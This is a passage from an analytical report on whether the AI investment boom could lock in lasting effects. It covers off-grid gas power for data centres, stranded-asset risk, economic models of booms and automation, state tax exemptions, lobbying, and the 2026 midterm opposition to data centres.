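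Data centre owners pay more for off-grid gas power, which costs $100 to $165 per megawatt-hour in the United States, compared with $90 to $95 from the grid. In Ohio, the pipeline company Williams is building two 200-megawatt gas plants on Meta's campus under a ten-year contract, at a reported $140 to $160 per megawatt-hour. At full output, the plants would produce about 3.5 million megawatt-hours a year, and Meta would pay roughly $200 million a year more than for grid power. That is about 0.15 per cent of its planned capital spending for 2026. xAI, which decided not to wait for the grid, reportedly had its first Memphis data centre running in 122 days.

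Fowlie thinks the companies value speed far more than the public does. If Meta gets six months ahead, much of its gain is business it takes from rivals, while everyone else gets the technology six months sooner. A fine that matches the damage from pollution might therefore be too small to deter a company. In September, New Jersey fined the data-centre company DataOne $1.1 million over a site with 62 generators, each about the size of a lorry trailer. The public value of getting AI sooner is hard to measure, though, and could be large if the technology speeds up medical research.

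The most efficient gas turbines are reportedly on back order into the 2030s, so developers buy smaller engines that burn more fuel for each unit of electricity. These pollute more, but owners can move them to another site or keep them as backup once a grid connection arrives. xAI has already moved turbines from its first Memphis site to its second. Fowlie counts this flexibility as option value and suspects it also helps explain why developers choose gas over solar panels and batteries, which are harder to move.

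Bigger projects would be harder to move. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) reports that Amazon is developing a 7.6 GW gas-powered site in West Texas, and that Microsoft and Chevron are working on one of roughly 2 GW about 30 miles away. Power stations this large need pipelines and permanent foundations, and without a grid connection, their owners would have few other buyers for the electricity.

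Much of this planned construction may never happen. Several candidates who had promised tougher rules for data centres won in the US midterm elections of November 2026. The analytics firm Orennia then estimated that 191 GW of planned data-centre capacity faced new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). Fowlie's 90 GW counts generators instead, some of which are for the same projects.

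Capacity at risk will not necessarily be lost. Rystad Energy also gives a figure of 191 GW, but for everything planned for 2029 and 2030. It expected developers to build only about 49 GW of that, and estimates that the permit pause promised by the incoming governor of Texas would delay about 3 GW. Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*, expects the election results to lead to fewer on-site gas plants in some states. Companies can still abandon most off-grid gas power at little cost because only 2 GW is running.

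### Who pays if demand falls short

The operator loses first, because it has signed the leases and power contracts. Alphabet's energy contracts generally include substantial early-termination fees and take-or-pay terms, which require the buyer to pay for a minimum amount of power even if it uses less.

Some of the loss can pass to investors and lenders. Meta will own 20 per cent of data centres in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and outside investors are providing the rest. Meta will rent the data centres from 2028 and 2029. In Louisiana, its first lease lasts only four years, but it has promised the investors a capped payment if it leaves in the first 16 years and the buildings have lost too much value. The investors would bear any loss above the cap.

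A data centre can also leave other electricity customers with costs. Utilities build power stations and lines to meet expected demand, and regulators usually let them recover the money from all their customers. In 2024, AEP Ohio had requests from data centres for 30,000 megawatts, enough to more than triple its peak load, as Cohen, Beyer and Shwisberg note in *Planning for Uncertain Data Center Demand*. In 2025, Ohio's regulator required new data centres to pay for at least 85 per cent of their requested capacity for up to 12 years. Requests to AEP Ohio then fell to about 13,000 megawatts, which suggests that many of the earlier requests were speculative.

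Suppose a utility with a million other customers builds a 500-megawatt gas plant and power lines for one data centre. The plant and lines cost $150 million a year for 30 years, excluding fuel. The data centre closes after five years, and nobody else wants the power.

| Terms | What the data centre pays after closing | What each other customer pays |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum payment | Nothing | $150 a year for 25 years |
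| 12-year contract with an 85 per cent minimum | $127.5m a year for seven years | $22.50 a year for seven years, then $150 a year |
| The same contract, with an exit fee of three years' minimum payments | $382.5m at once | Nothing for about two and a half years, then $150 a year |
| A separate generating company owns the plant and lines | Whatever it owes that company | Nothing |

Paying the exit fee instead of seven years of minimum payments saves the data centre $510 million, which the other customers must then pay. Making it cheaper for an operator to leave can therefore raise costs for everyone else. Strict minimum payments protect households, but an operator that owes $127.5 million a year whether or not it runs its servers has more reason to keep them running.

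Even a 12-year contract leaves 18 years of the plant's costs uncovered. If a single company fails, the utility might find a new customer, and one that paid $90 million a year would cut the cost to other customers from $150 each to $60. In a general slump, several data centres might close at once and leave the utility with more power than it can sell.

When a separate generating company owns the plant, the cost stays out of the utility's ordinary bills, and the company's shareholders and lenders take any loss. Indiana's regulator approved such an arrangement for the utility NIPSCO in 2025. It protects the utility's other customers only if the separation is complete. If the utility had built the power lines itself, those customers would still be paying for them.

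The public can't always check how well such terms protect them. Alabama Power blacked out every key term and number in the data-centre contracts it filed with its regulator, according to Pomerantz, a critic of the utilities. It also proposed that new contracts take effect after 45 days unless the regulator objected.

### When a stranded plant keeps running

A plant can hold people to a path even after its owner fails, if a buyer gets it at a low price and keeps running it. A plant that nobody uses is a loss but doesn't have this effect. At full output, the plant in the example would have fixed costs of $34 per megawatt-hour and spend another $40 on fuel and upkeep, so its electricity would cost $74. If the separate generating company went bankrupt and a buyer took over the plant for a third of what it cost to build, the fixed costs would fall to $11 and the buyer could sell electricity for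 $51. A solar farm with batteries that could supply the same power for $60 would have been cheaper than building the gas plant, but it couldn't compete with the plant after the sale.

The first owner has a stranded asset, and the region goes on burning gas. The new owner would shut the plant too if the price of electricity fell below the $40 cost of fuel and upkeep, or if a carbon tax raised that cost above the price.

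### Estimates of locked-in emissions

Small gas turbines emit roughly half a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. At full output, the 2 GW now running would emit about 9 million tonnes a year, and the planned 90 GW about 390 million, more than a quarter of what all US power stations emit today. The research firm BNEF, which Pomerantz cites, estimates that US power station emissions would rise by 20 to 33 per cent if companies build every project it tracks. Over 25 years, the 90 GW would emit about 10 billion tonnes, nearly all of which can still be avoided. That is 2 per cent of the 496 billion tonnes that Davis, Caldeira and Matthews expected from the equipment that existed in 2010.

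Experts who warn of environmental lock-in have mostly described it without measuring it. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) lists path dependence among the mechanisms that could amplify AI's environmental harm. It draws on a literature review and six interviews, and uses the interviews as illustrations, not as evidence of how common the problem is.

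*Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) models how AI could keep fossil power in use even if governments invest in renewables. In the model, a policymaker first chooses how much renewable capacity to build for AI, and a developer then chooses how capable its AI will be. Capability *x* runs from 0 to 1, and the energy it needs is proportional to *x*^(1+α), where α measures how steeply energy use rises with capability. If α is 1, doubling capability takes four times the energy.

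If the value of capability to customers rises at least as fast as energy use, the developer chooses the most capable AI and burns fossil fuel for whatever renewables don't cover. Climate damage can then make matters worse by raising the value of AI that helps people adapt to it. Gui and Dai call this the "adaptation trap". If value rises more slowly than energy use, the developer pays more attention to energy costs, and enough renewable capacity can supply all its power. Cheaper renewables don't necessarily end the trap, since they also make the most capable AI cheaper to run.

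This is a different mechanism from the leftover gas plant. The model covers a single period and has no ageing equipment, so fossil power survives because it is still profitable. A change in prices or policy would end its use without anyone having to scrap a power station.

*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds AI to DICE, a standard model of the economy and the climate. In the model, AI adds 0.1 degrees of warming by 2100 if it affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did. If it has the effect of a new industrial revolution, it adds 0.8 degrees, for a total of 4.2. In the milder case, more of the extra emissions come from general economic growth than from computing. When welfare is measured by consumption, climate costs cancel about a fifth of AI's economic gains in the milder case and a quarter in the other.

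Those results assume weak climate policy, with a carbon price that starts at $6 a tonne in 2020 and reaches only about $43 by 2100. With the best carbon tax in the model, the climate costs cancel less than 4 per cent of the gains in either case. So the harm depends much more on what governments do over the rest of the century than on the equipment companies are ordering now. The model can't show how long a particular gas plant would keep running, because it treats energy as part of the economy's general capital and doesn't include power stations.

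## Can an investment boom leave lasting effects after prices fall?

Leases and power contracts bind the companies that signed them. An investment boom could also have a lasting effect on the whole economy, by adding so much capital (machines, buildings and AI capacity) that saving and interest rates adjust to it. Ricardo Caballero's *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026) models how this could happen. In the model, investors overestimate what AI will earn, and share prices fall once they realize their mistake, but the economy may keep the capital they paid for.

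### Two states in which the economy can settle

Caballero divides people into workers, who spend all their wages, and capital owners, who save a larger share of their income as they get richer. Normally, each extra machine earns less than the one before because the number of people available to work with the machines is limited. AI capital does work that people would otherwise do, so adding it is like adding both machines and workers. Extra capital therefore keeps earning the same return until AI reaches a limit on how much work it can do.

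That return goes to the capital owners, who save more as they get richer. The extra saving lowers the interest rate. Owners then accept a lower return, so the economy can sustain more capital than would have been worth keeping before.

A steady state is a condition of the economy that persists once reached unless something pushes it out. In this model, the economy is in a steady state when the amount that each unit of capital pays in a year equals the amount its owner needs to keep it:

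*d*(*K*) = *q* × [δ + ρ/(1 + θ*qK*)].

Here *K* is the amount of capital, *d*(*K*) is the yearly payout per unit, δ is the share that wears out each year, and *q* is the price of capital at which owners replace exactly what wears out. The fraction is the interest rate, which depends on how impatient the owners are (ρ) and how much they value wealth for its own sake (θ). It falls as capital grows. If θ were zero, the interest rate would be the same at every level of capital, and the economy would have only one steady state.

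Caballero's numerical example has two stable steady states with a threshold between them. The table scales capital so that the lower steady state equals 100, and it gives payouts as a percentage of the capital's replacement cost.

| Capital | Yearly payout | Payout that owners need | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (low-capital state) | 9.11 | 9.11 | Capital stays at 100 |
| 103.5 (firms start using AI) | 8.90 | 9.04 | Capital shrinks back to 100 |
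| 111 (threshold) | 8.90 | 8.90 | A small push either way decides |
| 125 (AI reaches its limit) | 8.90 | 8.68 | Capital grows to 133 |
| 133 (high-capital state) | 8.56 | 8.56 | Capital stays at 133 |
| 150 | 7.95 | 8.35 | Capital shrinks back to 133 |

When capital is between 100 and 111, it earns less than owners need, so they let some of it wear out. Above 111, the interest rate has fallen far enough to make more capital worthwhile, and owners keep adding capital until it reaches 133. This threshold resembles the lead of 21 adopters in Arthur's model, after which the leading technology no longer depends on chance to stay ahead.

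### Why the optimism has to last

Investors with accurate expectations would never take this economy from 100 to 133, even though the high-capital state would sustain itself, because everything they built on the way to 111 would earn too little. In Caballero's model, investors get past 111 because they mistakenly believe that capital earns an extra return each year. This belief raises the price of capital and makes building more of it look profitable. The extra return never arrives, and they gradually revise their belief.

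In the example, investors must overestimate the yearly return by at least 0.29 percentage points for the boom to begin. Once firms are using AI, each addition to capital lowers that minimum, and it reaches zero at the threshold. Caballero compares two booms that both start with an overestimate of 5 points, about 17 times the minimum. After *t* years the overestimate is

5/(1 + *ht*),

where *h* measures how fast investors learn. If *h* is 0.05, the overestimate takes 20 years to halve, and capital crosses the threshold in time. If *h* is 1, it halves in a single year and is down to half a point after nine. The boom then ends before capital reaches the threshold.

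In the slow case, prices fall to a level that still supports the larger amount of capital. In the fast case, they fall so low that owners no longer replace everything that wears out, and the economy returns to 100. A fall in AI share prices is therefore consistent with either outcome.

In Caballero's May 2026 draft, a boom could occur without investors being mistaken. If they all expected it to succeed, their expectations could come true, and a loss of confidence could end the boom without any change in the technology. In the July revision, an economy that starts in the low-capital state always stays there if expectations are accurate, so a boom from that state requires mistaken expectations. Whether a boom requires a mistake therefore depends on details of the model, but the threshold appears in both versions.

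### Higher wages and a smaller share

| | Low-capital state | High-capital state |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 111 |
| Wages | 100 | 103.5 |
| Workers' share of income | 66.7% | 62.3% |
| Capital owners' consumption | 100 | 112 |
| Interest rate | 3.0% | 2.6% |

Wages are higher in the high-capital state because workers have more ordinary capital to work with. Ordinary capital is 19 per cent more plentiful there than in the low-capital state, and AI accounts for only about 11 per cent of total capital. On the way to the high-capital state, wages rise by about 1 per cent before firms start using AI, stay flat while it spreads, and rise again once it has reached its limit.

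In this model, wages never fall below their starting level, even if the boom fails. Capital owners bear the cost, because they consume less while they fund the investment and then earn less from it than they expected.

If human welfare is measured by consumption, both groups in the model end up better off in the high-capital state. That state would be hard to leave, but neither group would have a reason to leave it. A lasting effect is therefore not necessarily harmful.

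### What the result depends on

The model rests on several assumptions:

- Capital owners save a larger share of their income as they get richer, and workers save nothing.
- The extra saving stays in the same economy and lowers its interest rate.
- AI can do a large amount of work, but only up to a limit.
- Ordinary capital grows along with AI capital.
- Everyone who wants a job has one, at a wage that matches what their work adds to output.
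- All capital wears out at the same rate, 5 per cent a year.
- Nobody goes bankrupt, no company has a monopoly, and production has no externalities.

The wage gain depends on ordinary capital growing too, and recent US figures give some reason to doubt that it will. Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, reports that private investment other than data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8 per cent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 per cent. Spending on factory construction fell by 22 per cent in a year. Brainard (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Structural Shifts and Monetary Policy*, argued that AI companies' demand for capital crowds out other investment by making borrowing more expensive for everyone else. Ordinary capital can still grow when investment in it falls as a share of GDP, though, and tariffs or the end of earlier factory subsidies may explain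 part of the fall.

The assumed rate of wear is also low for AI. At 5 per cent a year, capital takes about 14 years to lose half its value, but Alphabet expects its servers to last six years. Caballero's May draft adds that faster obsolescence, government deficits or higher borrowing costs could remove the high-capital state. In the July example, a permanent rise of 0.2 percentage points in borrowing costs would be enough, as would an increase in yearly wear from 5 to 5.2 per cent.

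The example is just as sensitive to how much work each unit of AI capital does. If each unit did 4 per cent more than Caballero assumes, the low-capital state would disappear, and the economy would reach the high one without any mistaken optimism. If each did 6 per cent less, the high-capital state would disappear, and no boom could last. Caballero didn't choose the numbers to match a real economy, and calls the model "a possibility argument" in the May draft. The model is good evidence that a boom could leave a permanent effect, but it doesn't estimate how likely that is.

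The model's assumption of full employment matters most if the boom fails. In the model, workers keep their jobs while investors take the losses. Real crashes put people out of work, and they can also damage banks and pension funds when borrowed money paid for the boom.

### Automation that pays for itself

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) examines who pays for further automation. Artificial labour here means AI and robots that do people's work but that owners can buy and multiply like machines. Early on, the savings of capital owners and the owners of artificial labour may not cover the cost of automating further, so workers' savings have to cover some of it. But automation can also reduce workers' incomes, and therefore the savings that help fund it.

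"Automation breakaway" is the point at which this dependence ends. The savings that come out of income from capital and artificial labour are then enough to maintain the automated system and extend it. In symbols, breakaway requires

*B* = *s*ₖ*Y*ₖ + *s*ₐ*Y*ₐ − *T* ≥ 0.

*Y*ₖ and *Y*ₐ are the incomes from capital and artificial labour, *s*ₖ and *s*ₐ are the shares of those incomes that people save, and *T* is the investment needed to keep automation going. The condition does not include wages or workers' savings.

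Suppose an economy raises its share of automated tasks from 50 to 60 per cent without adding any artificial labour, and owners save 40 per cent of their income.

| | 50% of tasks automated | 60% of tasks automated |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 96 |
| Workers' income | 42 | 33.6 |
| Income from capital | 30 | 28.8 |
| Income from artificial labour | 28 | 33.6 |
| Owners' savings | 23.2 | 25.0 |
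| Investment needed | 24 | 24.5 |
| Surplus, *B* | −0.8 | +0.5 |

Output falls because there isn't enough artificial labour to do the extra tasks as well as people did them, and workers lose a fifth of their income. The economy still reaches breakaway because owners get a larger share of the smaller total, and their savings now cover the investment. Edhan and Hellman prove more generally that automation can strengthen breakaway even when it lowers output at the margin, provided the shift in income is large enough to cover both the lost savings and the extra cost.

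The model assumes that automation advances at some minimum pace, so it doesn't explain why anyone would choose a step that lowers output. The example suggests one reason, since owners as a group gain 4.4 from the step while workers lose 8.4.

Breakaway need not hurt workers, however. Adding artificial labour always increases owners' savings, but it can also raise workers' income if firms can't easily substitute one kind of labour for the other. When capital earns 30 per cent of income, as in the first column of the example, workers gain if the elasticity of substitution is below about 3.3. This means that a 1 per cent change in the relative cost of the two kinds of labour leads firms to change the proportions they use by less than about 3.3 per cent.

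Breakaway does not amount to lock-in either. It removes one limit on automation, the need for workers' savings, but a government could still restrict automation, and firms could still run short of power or customers. Edhan and Hellman assume that firms never reverse automation in the version of the model they work out in most detail, so that version can't show how hard a reversal would be.

### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

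On 5 November 2026, two days after the US midterm elections, the S&P 500 fell by 4.4 per cent. The Nasdaq Composite, which has a larger share of technology companies, closed about 12 per cent below its October record, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that investors feared the Democrats' victory would slow the building of data centres. They also worried about financing and the returns on AI spending. The cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, reached a record high.

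The Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies, fell more than 4 per cent on 25 November, according to The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026). Shares fell again on 4 December, after reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20 per cent below its target for the quarter. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reported the Nasdaq Composite at 24,187 that day, close to its level after the November fall.

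Investors in Caballero's model revise their beliefs after news such as disappointing revenue. CoreWeave's insurance costs suggest that lenders want higher returns for the risk, and a lasting rise in borrowing costs can remove the high-capital state. But the index is only 12 per cent below its record, so investors may still be very optimistic, and these events look more like an early part of a correction than the end of one.

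Furman uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that, by the third quarter of 2026, the boom had raised US GDP by about 0.6 per cent and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. The building of data centres alone had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent. Spending on them and their equipment was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imports, which don't count towards US output. The rest of the increase in GDP came from rising share prices, which made people richer and more willing to spend.

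If the building boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after. Furman notes in *What If?* that this would be nothing like a recession, but warns that the Fed's model handles the financial system poorly and tends to show small responses to changes. The damage could be greater if heavily indebted companies defaulted.

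These small effects are weak evidence about Caballero's threshold. Furman measures demand and leaves out any productivity the new equipment might add. An imported server adds to US capital even though it adds nothing to US GDP when it arrives.

The amount of spending is more informative. In Caballero's example, getting from 100 to 111 takes extra capital worth more than 40 per cent of a year's output. US data-centre spending rose above its trend in mid-2024. Even if it had run at the latest rate since then, the extra spending would total about 3 per cent of a year's GDP. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects total investment of about 3.6 per cent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, or 29 per cent in total before allowing for wear. On the scale of the example, the threshold is still a long way off, but a real economy's threshold could be much nearer, or there might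 not be one.

### How to tell whether the economy has crossed the threshold

The clearest evidence would come after investors had stopped expecting exceptional returns from AI. If the economy had crossed the threshold, its total capital would keep growing or settle at a higher level, even after share prices returned to normal. Inflation-adjusted interest rates would settle below their pre-boom level without a recession to explain it. Capital owners would receive a larger share of income and save more. If the economy had not crossed it, companies would leave many worn-out servers unreplaced, and capital, interest rates and workers' share of income would gradually return to their pre-boom levels.

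Signed contracts will keep spending high for some time in either case. The servers that companies bought in 2025 and 2026 will mostly wear out in the early 2030s, so what owners do then will be better evidence than their 2027 orders. Building new data halls would be stronger evidence than installing new servers in halls that companies are already committed to renting.

We can't yet tell from high interest rates whether the boom will succeed. The yield on ten-year US government bonds was 5.02 per cent on 4 December. In Caballero's model, rates are high during a boom whether or not it succeeds, and inflation above the Fed's target would have pushed actual rates up anyway.

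Evidence on how firms use AI suggests that the United States is still near the start of this process. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), who finished most of their analysis in June, found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all and that its effects on jobs and productivity were small. In Caballero's model, a shift of income from workers to capital owners keeps the larger amount of capital in place. If AI has taken over little work so far, it can't have shifted much income in this way.

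Breakaway needs a different test, because share prices play no part in Edhan and Hellman's model. AI companies' borrowing doesn't show that they depend on workers' savings, since many of the lenders may be wealthy owners of capital. National accounts combine income from artificial labour with other profits, so nobody can yet calculate *B* for a real economy. One sign of breakaway would be a long fall in workers' savings while automation kept advancing and became no harder for companies to finance.

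## How do public institutions reinforce AI investment?

Governments will influence whether companies replace their servers in the early 2030s, because they can tax or exempt data centres, buy AI services, and approve or refuse new power plants. The political scientist Paul Pierson (2000) argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* that political arrangements are often harder to reverse than a company's choice of technology.

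### Why political arrangements persist

Suppose a state exempts a new industry from a tax, and the companies that benefit form an association to defend the exemption. Starting the association takes money and effort, but maintaining it is easier, and more companies join once they expect it to last. Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's research on the largest voluntary associations in US history, which found that 19 of the 40 founded before 1900 kept roughly 1 per cent or more of the population as members for at least five decades. This is good evidence that organisations last, but not that they achieve their aims.

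A bill to repeal a policy has to get through committees, two chambers and the governor's office, and any of them can stop it. Lawmakers sometimes make a policy hard to change on purpose because their rivals may win the next election. People also plan around the policy. Companies build where the tax is low, and towns budget for the money the buildings bring in. Pierson regards these commitments as more than sunk costs because they keep producing benefits that a new policy would interrupt. Those who benefit from the policy may also gain enough influence to change other rules in their favour.

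Liebowitz and Margolis thought that the owner of a better technology could sell it at a loss until it caught on. Pierson replied that nobody can patent a better public institution or raise venture capital to create one. A politician who faces an election in two years has to defend the downsides of a change now, while a successor may get credit for its benefits.

Governments do have one advantage over markets: they can order everyone to change at once. Pierson's example is Britain's move to metric units, where the main problem was getting people to switch together. He doubts that governments will often do this where switching is expensive. All these forces would protect a good policy as well as a bad one.

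### Tax exemptions for data centres

Robinson reports in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks in $25 Million Boost* that 38 to 40 US states exempt data centres from sales tax on items such as servers, cooling equipment and electricity. When Texas created its exemption 13 years ago, lawmakers expected it to cost at most $14 million in a two-year budget. The state now projects more than $3 billion for 2028–29, over 200 times as much, according to Gainey (2026) in *Texas lawmakers question whether multibillion-dollar data center tax break still benefits the state*. The cost rises automatically as companies build. Texas already loses more than $1 billion a year and will soon lose more to this kind of tax break than any other state, according to Cobler and Mahajan (2026) in *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break*.

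Tax exemptions for data centres support data centres in general, including those that run ordinary websites. They favour large companies but not any particular AI model. Texas requires an investment of at least $200 million and grants the exemption for 10 to 20 years, so if the state repealed it but honoured existing grants, some companies could keep it until the 2040s.

Several states have tried to cut back:

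- Virginia approved the first statewide tax on data centres' electricity use in June 2026, but kept its billion-dollar exemption, as Taylor (2026) explains in *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*.
- In Pennsylvania, both chambers passed repeal language in June, but it never reached the governor, according to Direct Message News' *Pennsylvania is on track to forgo close to $2 billion by 2031* (2026).
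- Ohio's exemption cost $1.5 billion in 2025. Senators from both parties want to stop granting new ones, but Focal News' *Bipartisan Ohio Bill Aims to End Data Center Tax Break* (2026) gives the bill long odds.
- Washington State widened its exemption in 2022 and later ended the part that covered replacement servers, which the governor's office expects to raise $60 million a year. The governor now wants to end the rest.

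Data center tax exemptions are hard to repeal, but it can be done. By August, enough states were repealing or narrowing them that Collins (2026) warned, in *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions*, that the cost of new projects could rise by 7 per cent or more.

The effect of ending a tax exemption for servers depends on who loses it. In the earlier example, a unit of computing from a new data centre cost $100, including $60 for servers, while an operator that already had a hall needed only $75 to refill it. A 7 per cent tax on servers would add $4.20 to both figures. If only new projects paid the tax, existing operators could still refill their halls for $75, and their advantage over newcomers would grow from $25 to $29.20. Ohio's bill could therefore help companies that have already built there, provided their exemptions cover replacement servers. Washington's change instead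 raises the cost of keeping an old hall in use.

### Government purchasing and the argument for speed

In July 2025, the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Together, the contracts are worth at most about 0.1 per cent of what the four largest technology companies plan to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026, so they do little to fund the boom. The following month, OpenAI and Anthropic offered their products to federal agencies for $1 a year. That price brings in almost no revenue, but staff learn the product and write procedures around it, which may make it harder to drop when the price goes up.

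Government purchasing seems to protect AI in general better than it protects any one supplier. In February 2026, the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after a dispute over limits on their military use, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. A federal judge suspended the order the next month.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described AI as a race that the United States had to win. An accompanying executive order directed agencies to speed up permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts. The race argument favours the whole industry, especially approaches that use a lot of computing power. It is a stronger argument against a national halt than against refusing a particular site, since a company turned away in Ohio can build in another state. It is also hard to test, because nobody can observe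 how far a rival country would have got if the United States had built more slowly.

### Lobbying and elections

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any big technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). It spent about 6,000 times as much on buildings and equipment.

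These totals include lobbying on other subjects, and the companies don't all want the same thing. POGO notes that some favour more oversight. Nvidia has pressed for permission to sell more chips to China, which would help its own sales more than it would help American data centres.

Much more money went into elections. AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups tied to the industry before the November midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Some of these groups are super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, and others don't disclose their donors. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats in Congress.

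The money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that overrides state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Neither network is campaigning for one product, but if Congress overrode state laws, states would lose some of their power to change course. That would create the kind of self-reinforcing advantage that Pierson describes.

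The spending seems to have bought little. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $21.3 million on a single candidate in a New York primary, Alex Bores, who co-authored the state's AI safety law. Public First backed him and Leading the Future opposed him. He lost to someone who had also campaigned on AI safety. By late October, only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's largest expense in such a race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. These results don't measure what money achieves in safe seats, where a donor may care more about access to the winner than about who wins.

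### How much pensions, lenders and public budgets depend on the boom

If a slump in AI would cost millions of people their savings or local services, governments would have a strong reason to prevent one. Pension funds are exposed because seven technology companies made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500 at the end of 2025, and any fund that tracks the index holds them, whatever its managers think of AI. A fund with 30 per cent of its assets in the index would have about a tenth in those seven companies, and would lose about 5 per cent of its assets if their shares halved in value. Employers might then have to raise their contributions, but the fund could still pay pensions, though a wider crash would do more damage.

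The Bank of England's December 2025 financial stability report cited industry forecasts of more than $5 trillion in AI infrastructure spending over five years. The Bank expected about half of the money to come from outside the companies spending it, mostly as debt. These figures are projections, and most of the loans did not yet exist when the report came out.

Public budgets are exposed to a slowdown in AI investment in different ways. A state that exempts data centres from sales tax has little of that revenue to lose if building slows. California depends more on share prices, and its Legislative Analyst's Office said in November 2025 that enthusiasm for AI was raising income tax receipts. Some counties rely directly on data centres. In 2024, the Virginia legislature's audit commission found that in five localities with established data-centre industries, the industry supplied anywhere from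 less than 1 per cent to 31 per cent of local revenue.

The highest share was in Loudoun County, which nevertheless ended automatic approval for new data centres in 2025. A county that relies on its existing data centres can still refuse new ones, although closing the existing ones would be much harder. All these figures describe what people could lose in a slump, but they are weak evidence that governments would rescue the industry or that fear of a slump has already changed any law.

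### Opposition in the 2026 midterms

On 3 November 2026, voters opposed data centres in all but one of 41 local ballot measures (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio had 21 of them. Sunbury and three other towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, while Granville, Urbana and others banned them entirely. Several of the Ohio measures passed with more than 70 per cent of the vote (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Places that hold such votes probably have more opponents than most, but a university poll in October found that 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

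A local ban stops a project in one town, but the developer can try another town. Bans reduce total construction only when they cover enough of the places with spare power and suitable land. Bans on new construction also don't close the more than 200 data centres already running in Ohio.

State governments can do more. In Georgia, Democrats won a third seat on the five-member commission that regulates electricity companies, giving them control. The commission's decisions on power plants and prices affect every large project that relies on those companies. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for a pause in construction, and Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, called during her campaign for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. None of the three has taken office yet. Rystad Energy estimates that a pause in Texas would delay only a small fraction of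 national construction.

The election also contributed to the fall in share prices on 5 November, but investors had other worries that day, so we can't infer the effect of the results from the size of the fall. Wilden reports that a construction slowdown could also hurt utilities, which may give them a reason to oppose one.

Pierson's mechanisms can help the industry's opponents too. Some Ohio towns wrote their data centre bans into their charters, which a council generally can't change without another public vote. Residents' groups that formed to fight one project can go on to fight others. A ban could therefore remain in place even if later data centres avoided the problems that led to it by being quieter and paying for their own power.

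The votes are good evidence that Americans can still block new data centres, and that state governments could slow construction across a region. They are much weaker evidence that institutions could reverse the use of AI in production, because an oven maker in Sunbury can still run its assembly line with AI on servers in another state. Withdrawing tax exemptions from companies that already rely on them, or restricting a use of AI that local employers had built their operations around, would be a harder test of a state's power.

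### A framework for diagnosing dependence

*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) proposes a way to spot such dependence before it becomes hard to undo. A "macro socio-technical regime" is a broad arrangement of technologies, markets, institutions and expectations that shapes economic and social activity. In Herrera's account, finance pays for infrastructure, infrastructure makes AI capability possible, and capability may raise productivity. The expectation of higher productivity then attracts more finance, even if the actual gains are late or small.

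Herrera lists seven signs that a project has become infrastructure on which others depend:

- It needs large-scale investment.
- It relies on physical systems such as chips, data centres and power.
- It produces or distributes AI capability, and doesn't merely use it.
- Organisations have begun to depend on it.
- Its backers justify it by expected gains in productivity or other value.
- It needs rules on matters such as access, safety or competition.
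- It affects wider society, for example through jobs or public trust.

No single sign is enough. The oven maker's shift-planning software would show few of them, while a cloud company that runs AI for hospitals and government offices would show nearly all. Herrera also describes five mismatches that can cause trouble, such as investment that outpaces what AI earns, or institutions that adapt more slowly than the technology changes. The Texas exemption fits the pattern of slow institutions, since its cost passed $1 billion a year before lawmakers began to question it seriously.

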